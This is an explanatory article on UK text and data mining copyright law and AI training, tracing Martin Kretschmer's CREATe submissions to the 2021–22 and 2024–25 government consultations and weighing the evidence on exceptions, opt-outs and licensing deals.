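# Martin Kretschmer on text and data mining exceptions and AI training in the UK

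## What does UK law allow, and who is Martin Kretschmer?

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or other data to find patterns. It usually requires copying the material first, and copyright gives the rightsholder control over copying. UK law has a copyright exception that allows TDM without the rightsholder's permission, but only for non-commercial research. Since 2021 the UK government has been considering whether to widen this exception, mainly because of the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models.

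Martin Kretschmer, Professor of Intellectual Property Law at the University of Glasgow, has advised the government twice on text and data mining exceptions, through joint submissions from CREATe, the university's copyright research centre. In the 2021–22 consultation, Kretschmer and his co-authors backed an exception for any use, with no way for rightsholders to opt out. In 2025 they rejected an exception with an opt-out and asked instead for free use in research until a product reaches the market, with licensing from then on.

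### Why training an AI model raises a copyright question

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts and ideas, but not the facts and ideas themselves. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a news article, where copyright covers the journalist's choice of words but another journalist may report the same facts in different words. AI developers argue that their models do something similar, since training extracts patterns from works and does not need to keep the works themselves. Copyright would hardly be relevant if a developer could extract those patterns without copying anything.

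Developers copy material at several stages. They first download a dataset, often billions of web pages or images. Under section 17 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, every download made in the UK is a copy that needs a licence or an exception. Next they clean the data, split text into words or parts of words, turn those into numbers, and sometimes compress the result. A compressed version still counts as a copy if it retains the creative expression of the original. During training, the model repeatedly predicts, for example, the next word of a sentence, and software adjusts the model's numerical weights according to the error. This may create further copies.

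It is harder to say whether the finished model contains copies. Google told the government that generative models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. The Publishers Association, by contrast, gave evidence of a model reproducing text from a Harry Potter novel word for word. Courts have considered the question for individual models. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the first UK ruling on copyright and AI training, the judge held that a trained model could in principle be an infringing copy, but found no evidence that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained any of the works at issue. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them.

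So the clearest legal risk arises when the developer downloads and prepares the data. That risk also depends on where the developer does this, because copyright is territorial. Large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States.

Ian Hargreaves, whose 2011 review led to the present exception, called copyright's reach over copies made for text and data mining "essentially a side effect" of how the law defines copying. Kretschmer has taken a similar position. Westenberger and Farmaki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Cultural Heritage Research*, cite a 2022 article in which he and Thomas Margoni argued that extracting the informational value of works should not need an exception. The law has not adopted this position. In the EU, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also concluded that training a large language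 model involves reproducing protected works.

### Section 29A, condition by condition

The UK exception is section 29A of the 1988 Act. It goes back to Hargreaves's *Digital Opportunity* (2011), an independent review that David Cameron, then Prime Minister, commissioned to find out whether intellectual property law was obstructing growth. One of its examples was a set of malaria papers that researchers could not mine because some of the rightsholders could not be traced and each of the others would have had to give permission. Hargreaves also cited a Wellcome Trust figure that 87 per cent of the material in the UK's main medical research database could not legally be mined.

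Hargreaves also wanted an exception for commercial mining, but thought the UK would have to persuade the EU to allow it, since EU law then bound the UK. The law firm Stevens & Bolton, in *Fair dealing v fair use*, traces the non-commercial limit on UK research exceptions to changes made in October 2003 in response to the EU's copyright directive. Hargreaves therefore recommended a non-commercial exception as an interim step. The *Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations 2014* added it to the Act, along with a parallel rule for recordings of performances, and took effect on 1 June 2014. The exception's wording is the same today.

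The first condition is that both the person who copies the work and the person who carries out the analysis must have lawful access to it. The Act does not define lawful access. The UK Government's guidance, *Exceptions to copyright*, equates it with already having the right to read the work, and adds that researchers will still have to buy subscriptions. Openly licensed material also qualifies. Publicly readable web pages with no licence are less certain, and Westenberger and Farmaki want the guidance to address them expressly.

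The copy must also be made for "the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The word "sole" rules out mixed motives. Bristows' *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023), a law firm's analysis, draws on the EU directive behind the phrase to argue that whether research is non-commercial depends more on the activity than on the kind of institution. A company could in theory qualify, though it rarely will, and a university can fail to. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, a guide for its own researchers, warns that work with commercial funders, spin-out companies and patent research will usually fall outside the exception. If a project begins as pure research and later turns out to have commercial value, Bristows thinks the researchers may still be able to rely on section 29A if they had no intention of commercialising the results when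 they did the mining, but expects a judge to want fairly compelling evidence of that.

Researchers must also acknowledge the source, unless this is impossible "for reasons of practicality or otherwise", which is presumably quite often the case with a corpus of millions of documents.

Anyone who later transfers one of these copies to "any other person" without the copyright owner's authorisation infringes copyright, as does anyone who uses it for a purpose other than the permitted research. The Act makes no allowance for transfers to a colleague at another university or to a recipient who has their own lawful access. If someone sells the copy, hires it out or offers it for sale or hire, the law treats it as an infringing copy.

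Under the last rule, a contract term is unenforceable if it would prevent or restrict copying that section 29A allows. Hargreaves had pressed for this because publishers' contracts often forbade what copyright exceptions allowed. A library group had told him of a study of 100 contracts offered to the British Library in which this happened repeatedly. The rule protects only the making of copies, so a term that forbids passing them on remains valid. Publishers may also take reasonable measures to keep their networks secure and stable, and Sheffield tells its researchers to obey download limits and not to bypass paywalls or other technical locks.

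Section 29A does not apply to the database right, which covers many collections and protects the investment in compiling a database, whether or not copyright protects its contents. Another exception, for non-commercial research and teaching, may permit mining a database, but Sheffield calls this an untested grey area, and the exception does not stop a contract from forbidding it. Section 29A also does not mention AI. Westenberger and Farmaki think "computational analysis" comfortably includes training a model for research, while copyright owners have told the government that it does not. The dispute makes little difference to a company building a commercial model, because the company fails the non-commercial condition anyway.

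### An example: a university, its journals and a company

Suppose a university team wants to find unreported side effects of common drugs. A public research council pays for the work, and the university library subscribes to fifty medical journals. The team downloads all the journals' articles from the last twenty years and analyses them with software.

The downloading is lawful because the team has access through its subscription and the purpose is non-commercial research. A clause in the subscription contract forbidding mining would have no effect. The team may also publish its findings, including tables of how often each drug appears alongside each symptom, provided it does not republish the articles.

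If a drug company asked the team for the corpus, sending it would infringe copyright unless the publishers agreed. This would be true even if the company subscribed to the same fifty journals, because the ban covers transfer to any other person. The team also couldn't run the company's product research on the files on its own servers, because that would be a use for another purpose. If the company had been a partner from the start, hoping to profit from the results, the original downloads would probably have been unlawful too.

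The company can read the published findings like anyone else, but it needs a licence from the publishers to mine the articles itself for commercial purposes.

Section 29A restricts the transfer of copies. If the team offered a trained model instead of the corpus, the reasoning in the *Getty Images* case suggests that the legality of the transfer would depend partly on whether the model contains any copies. Sharing a model that has memorised whole articles would be risky, but sharing one that has not might be safe, as long as the team did not train it with the company in mind.

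### How other countries compare

UK copyright is an opt-in system in which copying a work requires the rightsholder's permission, normally through a licence, unless an exception applies. Under an opt-out system, also called rights reservation, anyone may mine a work unless the rightsholder has expressly objected.

The UK is stricter on commercial text and data mining than the EU, the United States, Japan or Singapore. The EU has two exceptions, and both require lawful access. One covers scientific research by bodies such as universities and museums. The other covers mining for any purpose, including commercial ones, but rightsholders can opt out, and for online works they must do so in machine-readable form. How far these rules cover AI training is still before the courts. In November 2026 Szpunar advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer the training questions in its first generative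 AI case, because he considered them hypothetical. The United States relies on fair use, an open-ended exception that courts apply case by case by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the work. By March 2026, according to the UK Government's report, more than 70 copyright cases over AI had reportedly begun there. Japan allows mining that is not meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in a work, as long as it does not unreasonably harm rightsholders' interests. Singapore allows both commercial and non-commercial users to carry out computational analysis, including machine learning, if they have lawful access.

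### Kretschmer and CREATe

Kretschmer is known mainly for empirical research on copyright, according to his University of Glasgow staff page, *Professor Martin Kretschmer*. His publications include surveys of what British writers, artists and performers earn, a study of copyright levies for the UK Intellectual Property Office (UK IPO), the government body responsible for copyright policy, and a 2024 article with Margoni and Pinar Oruc on copyright at each stage of a machine learning model's life. He ran an intellectual property centre at Bournemouth University from 2000 to 2012 and now directs CREATe, which three UK research councils set up in 2012 to supply evidence on copyright. Research Professional News reported in *AHRC launches copyright research centre* (2013) that the councils were providing £5 million and Glasgow another £1.7 million. One of the three, the Arts and Humanities Research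 Council (AHRC), now provides CREATe's core funding, a five-year award of £1.1 million according to the University of Glasgow's *CREATe report to shape the creative and cultural economy* (2026). In *Copyright and AI* (2025), which introduces the second submission, CREATe says this public money obliges it to contribute "as an independent voice". The centre is independent of the AI and creative industries, but it is part of a university, and universities stand to gain from a wider research exception. Kretschmer wrote the first submission with Bartolomeo Meletti and Luis Porangaba, and the second with eleven colleagues, some of them from other universities.

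The two submissions belong to a longer run of government decisions:

- 2021–22: The UK IPO consulted on AI and intellectual property, including possible changes to section 29A.
- June 2022: The government proposed an exception for mining for any purpose, with no opt-out.
- 2023: The government withdrew the proposal after what DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026) describes as widespread criticism from rightsholder groups.
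- 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025: The government consulted again, this time preferring a broad exception with an opt-out.
- 18 March 2026: The government reported that it no longer preferred that option and would gather more evidence before changing the law.

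## Why did he support an exception for any use in 2022?

The consultation that ran from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022 covered works generated by a computer without a human author, inventions devised by AI, and text and data mining. On mining, the consultation paper, the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2022), set out five options:

- No legal change: section 29A would stay as it was, perhaps with clearer guidance.
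- Better licensing: the government might promote model licences or codes of practice, but commercial miners would still need permission.
- A wider research exception: section 29A would extend to commercial research and to databases.
- An exception for any use, with an opt-out: anyone with lawful access could mine for any purpose unless the rightsholder had objected, as in the EU.
- An exception for any use, with no opt-out: anyone with lawful access could mine for any purpose, and rightsholders could not prevent it by objecting or by contract.

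The office said the last option was similar to Japan's exception and to one that Singapore was then planning. It expected this option to suit researchers and AI developers best and rightsholders least.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Kretschmer, Meletti and Porangaba (2022) explicitly recommended an exception for "any use". The option they chose also covered the database right, which the existing research exception, section 29A, does not. Their abstract describes the aim more modestly, as "opening up the current 'Hargreaves' exception to all users", meaning section 29A. Read alone, the abstract could suggest that they only wanted to let companies use the research exception, without changing its purpose.

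### Information and expression

Kretschmer and his co-authors started from the view that extracting information from a protected work should not count as an act restricted by copyright. They relied on copyright's distinction between ideas and expression, which Lord Hoffmann explained in *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), a House of Lords case about a fabric pattern. He said that an author who describes an invention in a book gets no right over the invention. They argued that the same applies to mining, because a miner wants the information in a work, not the author's expression of it. They also cited an older case in which a manufacturer could not use the copyright in its drawings of building lintels to protect the invention shown in the drawings.

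These cases support the principle more strongly than the conclusion. They concern what a competitor may take from a work and reuse, whereas mining software copies the whole work, including its expression, before it extracts anything. The cases do not establish that copyright law allows this copying. Designers Guild won its case because the other firm had copied a substantial part of its pattern. Kretschmer and his co-authors wrote that extraction "should not" be a copyright act, which is a claim about what the law ought to be. They would have had little need to recommend an exception if the law had clearly been on their side already.

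The argument also fits software that looks for drug side effects in journal articles better than it fits text generators, because the software produces facts, while a text generator produces new text that may compete with the works it learned from. The submission dates from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It mentions the text generators GPT-2 and GPT-3 only in a footnote to its discussion of computer-generated works, and concludes there that such systems do not change the analysis.

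### What the cited studies found

Kretschmer and his co-authors also cited economic research that links more permissive copyright with more data mining research, more scholarship in general and higher revenues for technology firms.

The most relevant of these studies is *Copyright's impact on data mining in academic research*, by Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2021). They found 18,441 articles on data mining from 42 large economies in a large database of journals, and calculated their share of each country's research in each year to 2014. They sorted the countries by whether an academic with lawful access to a work also needed the rightsholder's consent to mine it. Most EU countries fell into the strictest group and the United States into "probably allowed", while the UK moved from the strictest group to the most permissive when section 29A came into force in 2014. With controls for national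 income, population and broadband, data mining articles made up a significantly smaller share of research in countries where academics needed consent.

On its own, this would only be a correlation, but another result makes a causal explanation more plausible. Among the countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law produced less mining research. We would expect this if copyright were the obstacle, because an unenforced law wouldn't hold researchers back. Handke and colleagues call their design quasi-experimental and present the result as an adverse effect of intellectual property on innovation.

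Some doubt remains. *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, a preliminary version from 2015, lists influences for which there was no usable data, including targeted funding, the age of researchers and academic culture. The statistical model accounts for constant differences between countries, but not for changes such as a new funding programme that coincides with a change in the law. The study also counts any article with "data mining" as its topic, whether or not its authors had mined anything under copyright.

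The bigger problem for the UK's 2022 decision, though, is that the study is about academics, and UK academics already had an exception. The results are decent evidence that Parliament was right to give them one, but are little help in predicting what would happen if companies had one too.

In *The Impact of Copyright Exceptions for Researchers on Scholarly Output*, which Kretschmer and his co-authors cited in a 2019 version, Palmedo (2017) found that health and science researchers published more papers and books in the years after their countries adopted stronger research exceptions. This timing is some evidence that the exceptions contributed to the increase. But Palmedo was interested in researchers who cannot afford journals and books, not in mining, and the relationship was stronger in lower-income countries, so the finding is weak evidence about the UK.

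The evidence on company revenues comes from Flynn and Palmedo (2019), in *The User Rights Database*. They asked legal experts in 21 countries how far national law had allowed unlicensed uses of works since 1970, and scored the answers from 0 (closed) to 3 (fully open). Mining is only one of the twenty areas of law that the score combines, alongside others such as parody, library copying and disability access. Flynn and Palmedo then compared scores with revenues in software, computer systems design and scientific research. By their reading, an extra point on the scale was associated with revenues 50 to 70 per cent higher, for firms of the same size in countries of similar wealth and population. They left US firms out of this comparison because the US score was an outlier, so the result is not direct evidence about American fair use, which Kretschmer and his co-authors gave as their example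 when they cited the study.

Flynn and Palmedo ran the same test on publishers and on music and film companies to see whether open exceptions hurt them, and found no harm. The association was stronger than for the technology firms. Taken literally, one extra point on the score would more than double a book publisher's revenue. Hardly anyone believes that wider copyright exceptions do that. It seems more likely that the score partly reflects other differences between the countries, such as the state of their capital markets, which the test did not control for. Flynn and Palmedo declined to speculate about the reason and acknowledged that their work "has not proved" that more open exceptions would lead directly to more innovation.

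The study by Handke and colleagues comes closest to showing a cause, while the other two report correlations. None of the three tested what happens when a country lets companies mine text and data without permission, and that gap remains. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) found only limited evidence that weaker copyright would significantly expand the UK's AI sector.

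Kretschmer and his co-authors acknowledged that evidence "remains scarce" across the whole field, and wrote only that higher revenues "appear" to go with open exceptions. Elsewhere in the submission, they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a new intellectual property right, because rights are almost impossible to remove once they exist. They did not put the same burden on those who want a new exception, although a government might also find an exception hard to remove once an industry depends on it.

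### The case against relying on licences

Kretschmer and his co-authors thought better licensing was an unrealistic option, because anyone who wanted to mine the web would have to trace and negotiate with the owners of countless works. They expected a licensing rule to protect the companies that were already ahead, since a large technology company can absorb the cost of licensing and already holds enormous amounts of good data, while a new entrant has neither advantage.

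They also thought that licensing would make AI systems worse. They quoted a 2021 working paper on the EU's mining exceptions, in which Kretschmer and Thomas Margoni wrote that firms that cannot afford good data may train on "cheaper" data, which is often "older, less accurate or biased". For instance, a model trained only on books old enough to be out of copyright would pick up the vocabulary and attitudes of a century ago. In a footnote they added that the narrow UK exception may encourage firms to import models trained elsewhere on data that nobody can check. This is presumably why they said that a wider exception would make AI systems more transparent.

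The mechanism is plausible, but nobody had measured it. The UK IPO admitted in the consultation paper that it had little data on mining licences and asked for more. Trapova and Quintais (2022) report in *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* that respondents supplied no quantitative evidence. Some users said they had been "priced out" of licences for research projects, while others said licensing was unworkable with large numbers of rightsholders. The PPA, a publishers' trade body, objected that no one had shown that existing licences were a barrier to innovation.

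An exception would also have helped small firms less than the argument implies. It would have removed the cost of clearing rights in material that a firm could already read, but it would have done so for large platforms too. A start-up would still have had to pay for access to a newspaper archive, and would still have lacked the data that those platforms collect from their own users.

### The two routes they preferred

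Kretschmer and his co-authors thought the option with no opt-out was the best of the government's five options, but they would have preferred either of two alternatives that the government had not listed.

One option was to place mining outside copyright, together with other ways of extracting information from works. Mining would then need no exception and would not have to meet an exception's conditions. They thought judges could do this without Parliament by interpreting the existing law in the spirit of *Designers Guild*, since after Brexit some UK courts could depart from the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. But a company would have had to wait for a suitable case and risk losing it.

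Their other route was a UK version of fair use, which would have needed legislation. In his 2011 review, Hargreaves had concluded that EU law probably ruled out fair use, but Brexit had removed that obstacle. Kretschmer and his co-authors credited fair use with allowing search engines, the Google Books scanning project and Google's reuse of Java code in Android in the United States, without the legislature having to foresee them. They doubted that exceptions written for a fixed purpose could accommodate future uses of AI equally well, and took recent US Supreme Court decisions to suggest that most AI uses of works would probably be fair.

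Fair use is broader than a mining exception because it can apply to any kind of use. It is also less certain, because a company may learn whether its use was fair only after years of litigation. Under the option with no opt-out, a company with lawful access would not have faced that question.

They had no space in the consultation form to argue properly for fair use, and understood that the government might consider it too politically charged for an open consultation. So they put their view in a footnote to the published version. They wrote that a well-designed fair use rule would be "author friendly" and compatible with measures on authors' pay and contracts, which they had supported elsewhere. As an example, they cited a European Copyright Society opinion on the provisions of the EU's 2019 copyright directive that cover fair pay and contracts for authors and performers. They evidently saw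 no contradiction between letting people use works freely and securing authors a better deal from their publishers, but they did not explain how authors would share in the value of unpaid uses.

### The government's proposal of June 2022

On 28 June 2022 the government announced that it would adopt the option Kretschmer and his co-authors had chosen. It is hard to tell how much their submission influenced this decision. They had also advised the government to remove protection for computer-generated works, but it decided to leave that protection unchanged.

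The IPKat's *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022) reports that the exception would cover copyright and the database right, and would allow mining for any purpose. Rightsholders could not opt out, override the exception by contract or charge for UK mining licences. The main safeguard was that miners would need lawful access to the works. Rightsholders could still choose where to publish their works, charge people to read them and take measures to keep their systems secure. According to the UK Intellectual Property Office's press release of the same day, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, the only change was that they could no longer "charge extra specifically for the ability to mine" their works.

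This safeguard would have protected some businesses more than others. A journal publisher with a paywall could have raised its subscription prices to make up for lost mining fees. An illustrator who shows her work on an open website to attract commissions doesn't charge for access, so she would have had no price to raise.

### Objections and the three-step test

Technology companies welcomed the proposal, according to the law firm Linklaters, while the creative industries called it a "landgrab" that went beyond what technology companies had asked for. The Scholarly Kitchen's *UK law and artificial intelligence* (2022), a guest post by an employee of a copyright licensing company, called it "an extreme exception". The PPA worried that miners would treat the exception as permission to ignore the contract terms that normally govern access.

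Bosher (2023), in *Copyright & generative AI*, counted only 13 supporters of a broad exception for any purpose among 88 responses to the consultation. Most of the 13 were researchers, libraries and archives, such as the British Library. Technology firms had preferred a system in which rightsholders opt in or out. The other 75 respondents did not necessarily oppose the exception, because the UK Intellectual Property Office's total of 88 is for a consultation that also covered patents and computer-generated works. Still, the claim that copyright was holding back UK companies is harder to defend if the companies themselves hadn't asked for this remedy.

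Bosher also argued that the exception would probably breach international law. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, allows countries to make exceptions to the right of copying only if they pass the "three-step test". An exception must be confined to certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Later treaties contain similar tests.

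An exception for "any purpose" does not sound much like a special case, though one could argue that mining is a single well-defined activity whatever its purpose. The requirement to avoid conflict with normal exploitation is harder to meet. Some rightsholders already sold mining licences, and the government accepted that its plan might affect businesses built partly on licensing data. If selling these licences is a normal way of exploiting a work, an exception that ends such sales in the UK conflicts with it fairly directly. As for prejudice to authors, the UK's announced terms had no proviso like Japan's against unreasonable harm to rightsholders, though legislation might have added one.

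Trapova and Quintais, who called the proposal commendable, foresaw this objection and thought there were strong arguments against it. Some scholars hold that mining falls outside international copyright rules, in which case the test does not apply. Trapova and Quintais also quoted the argument that extracting information from works may need no exception. Kretschmer and his co-authors had preferred this approach to all five options. It would have avoided the test, but only if the government accepted that copying a whole work to mine it is not copying within the meaning of the treaties.

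### The withdrawal and the failed code

The government never had to defend the exception in court or before Parliament as a bill. Slaughter and May's *House of Lords minutes indicate proposed new TDM exception to be shelved* reported that House of Lords committee minutes suggested the government was halting the plan. By the March 2023 Budget, the government had confirmed that it would not go ahead.

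The government instead promised a voluntary code of practice, which the UK IPO would produce by the summer of 2023. The promise was a response to Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had asked for a clear policy on intellectual property and generative AI. AI firms that committed to the code could expect rightsholders to offer them a reasonable licence, and AI-generated output would carry protections such as labels. Legislation might follow if AI firms and rightsholders could not agree. Within a year the government had gone from proposing to abolish mining licences to relying on them, an approach Kretschmer and his co-authors had dismissed as unrealistic.

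No code had appeared by the end of the summer. Lewis Silkin's *Connected tech* (2024) shows that the government was still committed to one in January 2024. The following month, in its response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, the government conceded that the rightsholders and AI companies in its working group would not be able to agree on an effective code.

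## Why did he oppose the opt-out in 2025?

Kretschmer and his co-authors opposed the opt-out because they thought it would be technically difficult, raise costs and make it harder for new firms to enter the market. An exception with no opt-out, like the one they had recommended in 2022, would have avoided all three problems, but in 2025 they instead wanted permission to remain the default. Neither the summary of their 2025 submission nor the abstract of its revised version mentions the earlier recommendation or explains why they dropped it.

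### His work between the two consultations

Kretschmer's main publication on the subject in these years, *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* (Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç, 2024), appeared in February 2024, the month the government gave up on its voluntary code. The paper followed the data through three kinds of project: research on Airbnb lets, large language models, and software that screens images for harmful content. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç did most of the research in 2020 and 2021 and updated it in September 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The paper examined EU law, which already had an opt-out.

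They found that legal uncertainty was encouraging bad practices. They wrote that some companies' lawyers tell developers to "mine everything and then destroy the training material", because a rightsholder can hardly identify the training data from a finished model.

They expected an EU market in which developers license everything, whatever the exceptions allow. Rightsholders can't opt out of the EU's exception for scientific research, but it requires lawful access, so they can prevent mining by refusing access altogether. A newspaper that hopes to sell its archive to an AI firm might threaten to withdraw it from the libraries where researchers now use it. They called the general exception's opt-out a "complex basis" for licensing and noted that some AI firms might use the exception to avoid licensing.

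They thought such a market would suit large AI firms and major rightsholders but make entry harder and more expensive for European newcomers. Individual creators would gain little, because any one book contributes almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of word fragments. If creators withdrew their works instead, the models might become worse and less diverse.

The article is much more tentative than the 2022 submission, which it does not cite. The three wrote "we don't know the answer yet" about whether the public benefits from letting developers train on works without permission. They discussed compulsory disclosure of training data, collective licences, a levy on AI providers and lighter liability for open-source models, without settling on any. None of this is a stated reason for abandoning the 2022 position, although the worry about market entry reappears in 2025.

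Kretschmer also worked on AI regulation more generally. The University of Glasgow lists a 2023 article in which he and three co-authors urged the EU to focus on data quality and liability rules. It also lists a joint CREATe response to UK regulators on generative AI.

### The options in December 2024

The new consultation offered four options, which the UK Government later summarised:

- No legal change: copyright law would stay as it was.
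- Licensing in all cases: the government would strengthen copyright so that AI developers always needed a licence.
- A broad exception: developers could mine works without permission, and rightsholders could not opt out.
- An exception with an opt-out and transparency measures: developers could mine works unless the rightsholder had objected, and would have to disclose more about their training material.

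The government preferred the exception with an opt-out, which was similar to the EU's exception for mining for any purpose. A newspaper that wanted payment would have had to reserve its rights in a form that software could read, and could then have negotiated a licence. The transparency measures were meant to let the newspaper check whether developers had respected its opt-out.

Of the listed options, the broad exception was closest to what Kretschmer and his co-authors had chosen in 2022, but they preferred one that was not on the list, free use in research before market entry. In the revised version of their submission, *Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?*, Kretschmer, Meletti and colleagues (2025) called the government's choice "a missed opportunity" for a more straightforward innovation policy.

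### One photograph on many websites

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of the Clyde on her own website. She doesn't want AI companies to train on it, so she adds an instruction to the site's robots.txt, a file listing which pages automated crawlers should leave alone. A magazine that has licensed the picture also publishes it online, a blogger copies it from the magazine, and a reader shares it on a social network.

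A crawler that respects robots.txt will skip the photographer's site, but it may find no such instruction on the blog and collect the same picture there. The company would then have her photograph even though its crawler obeyed every instruction it found. She can't change the blog's settings, and probably doesn't know the blog exists.

BILETA, an association of academics in law and technology, called a version of this problem "opt-out shopping", where the same work carries different opt-out statements. A developer could presumably rely on the most permissive one.

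The photographer could instead embed her objection in the image file, but it would be lost if a website removed the embedded data or someone took a screenshot. Parliament could also decide that one objection covers every copy of a work, though developers would then need a way to recognise the copies.

A central register might help developers identify works whose owners have opted out. In their study of image screening, Kretschmer and colleagues describe two techniques it could use. Hashing gives each file a unique identifier, which normally changes if someone even resizes the picture. Fingerprinting uses characteristics of the content, so it is better at recognising altered copies. A register could therefore work, at least for images, but every developer would have to consult it, and every photographer would have to know about it and enter her work. *Response to the Intellectual Property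 Office consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another submission, warned that the government's option could not win creators' confidence unless rightsholders had first tested a centralised system.

An objection may also come too late. Kretschmer and colleagues explained in 2024 that a developer can't simply delete one work from a trained model, and may have to retrain the whole model or adjust its output. The photographer who learns about the opt-out a year after publishing her picture can therefore keep it out of future models, but can't easily remove it from existing ones.

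### Costs and market entry

Under the present law, a photographer does not have to do anything to keep her rights. With an opt-out, she would have to find out which systems developers recognise and use all of them. According to Piracy Monitor's *Should the UK open copyrighted works to unlicensed data mining*, the government acknowledged in its consultation paper that these systems had no common standards and that rightsholders often had to deal with several of them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had each built their own. A large publisher could give this job to a member of staff, but a freelance illustrator would have to do it in her own time.

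Developers would have costs too. They would have to check billions of files for objections, keep records in case of a dispute, and license or remove the works that rightsholders had reserved. A large company can spread this expense over many products. BILETA made much the same point when it warned that only well-funded organisations could bear the transaction costs. Kretschmer and his co-authors had used a similar argument against licensing in 2022.

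The argument about market entry doesn't by itself support keeping opt-in as the default. An opt-out is more expensive for a start-up than an exception with no opt-out, because the start-up has to check for objections. But it is probably cheaper than an opt-in system, in which the start-up needs permission for every work, including the many whose owners would never have objected. The argument supports opt-in only when combined with the free research stage that Kretschmer and his co-authors proposed, which would let a start-up build and test a model before paying for licences. Even then, the start-up would have to pay when it entered the market, when it may have little revenue.

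### The evidence from licensing deals

The day before CREATe filed the submission, it published *The AI licensing economy*, a short analysis of known commercial agreements between content providers and AI developers. In the submission, Kretschmer and his co-authors used evidence on such agreements to argue that AI licensing was spreading worldwide and would continue to spread whatever the UK decided. They thought developers were paying because they needed good data and because the law in the major jurisdictions was unsettled.

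Independent counts confirm that there were many deals. By 19 February 2025, Brown (2025) had listed 100 confirmed AI deals between technology platforms and publishers in *Platforms and Publishers*, covering about 704 news brands. By June 2026, the newsletter Media and the Machine had counted 48 deals in news and journalism, 16 in music and audio, and 12 in images and video in *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). The two lists use different methods, so comparing them does not show whether the number of deals rose or fell.

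The terms of these deals are harder to discover, and the UK Government found that limited public information made their effects difficult to assess. Kretschmer and his co-authors were particularly concerned about who received the money. They reported that creators' earnings had fallen sharply over the past decade, and that income from the new deals did not translate transparently into royalties for authors and performers.

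A deal may also have little to do with copyright in training data. In evidence to UK Parliament in December 2025, Reema Selhi said an agreement between Getty and the AI search company Perplexity was for access to high-quality images and their metadata, and that this was not the same as a copyright licence from which rightsholders benefit. The newsletter also counted more deals for live access or attribution each year, with 2 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. A company that pays to show current news in its chatbot may not be willing to pay to train on old articles.

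In *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*, Sag (2025) argues that licensing deals are feasible only with large, concentrated rightsholders and cannot supply as much text as the most advanced language models need. If he is right, the existing deals show that licensing works for News Corp and Reddit, but not that it could work for millions of bloggers and photographers. Kretschmer and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no working model for collecting and distributing the tiny payments this would involve.

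The claim that licensing will grow whatever the UK does is plausible, since most large models are trained elsewhere. But if developers are buying licences partly because the law is uncertain, that growth could slow or reverse once US courts decide what fair use allows, even if the UK changes nothing.

### Models that run on a laptop

The submission also discussed powerful open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Hugging Face is a website that hosts such models, and Ollama is software for running them. Kretschmer and his co-authors wrote that intermediaries like these had no clear liability for harms resulting from the models they made available, and that it was "challenging" to enforce copyright against locally trained models before they reached the market.

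For example, a designer could download an open image model and train it further on her laptop, using 200 illustrations she had saved from the web. No illustrator could see which pictures she used or whether any of them carried an opt-out. If she later sold access to the model, rightsholders would at least have a product to examine and a business to sue.

Running a model on a laptop is much easier than training one from scratch, which still takes enormous amounts of data and computing power. But small developers can train existing models further. The UK Government describes a technique called low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. This is faster and cheaper than ordinary training, and often needs far less data. The government also reports that much of the AI development in the UK consists of adapting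 existing models to particular tasks.

This evidence is a good reason to concentrate enforcement on the point of market entry, but a weaker reason to prefer opt-in to opt-out, because the designer working on her laptop could ignore a licensing requirement as easily as a rightsholder's opt-out.

### The case for an opt-out, and how it works in the EU

Supporters saw the opt-out as a compromise that would let the UK compete for AI development while leaving rightsholders some control. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting Copyright* took the government's proposal as the starting point for a programme to make the UK a leader in both AI and the arts, but acknowledged doubts about whether the technical tools were robust enough. TechnoLlama's *AI and Copyright in the UK* argued that a forward-looking mining exception, with at least a robust opt-out, was important if the UK wanted to compete globally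 in AI development.

The reasoning behind an opt-out is sensible. Many people who put text online have no interest in selling licences and would never answer a request for one. An opt-out lets developers use their work without tracing them, while those who object can still withhold their work and sell licences. Under an opt-in, developers would need permission for a forgotten forum post as well as for a newspaper archive.

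The EU's experience gives this argument some support. Most large rightsholders there already offer licences tailored to AI training, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so an opt-out evidently doesn't prevent a licensing market. But large rightsholders would have found licensing easiest under any system.

The opt-out's record is worse for everyone else. Marcel Mir of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in CEPA's *Crunch Time for UK Copyright*, said the EU was already having problems enforcing the opt-out, including an unclear definition of "machine-readable" and insufficient transparency requirements. A photographer may therefore not know whether her opt-out is valid or whether anyone has ignored it. The European Parliament has since asked the Commission to reconsider how copyright applies to AI, and wants rightsholders to have "full control" over the use of their works in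 training.

The UK Government reached a similar view of the tools in March 2026, finding that they were developing rapidly but did not yet meet all rightsholders' needs, and that adoption and compliance were still a problem. This is fairly good evidence for the technical objection Kretschmer and his co-authors had made a year earlier. It has little bearing on their argument about market entry, which would need evidence on whether the EU's opt-out has kept new AI firms out. Better standards might eventually solve some of the technical problems, so the EU's difficulties count more strongly against introducing an opt-out now than against ever having one.

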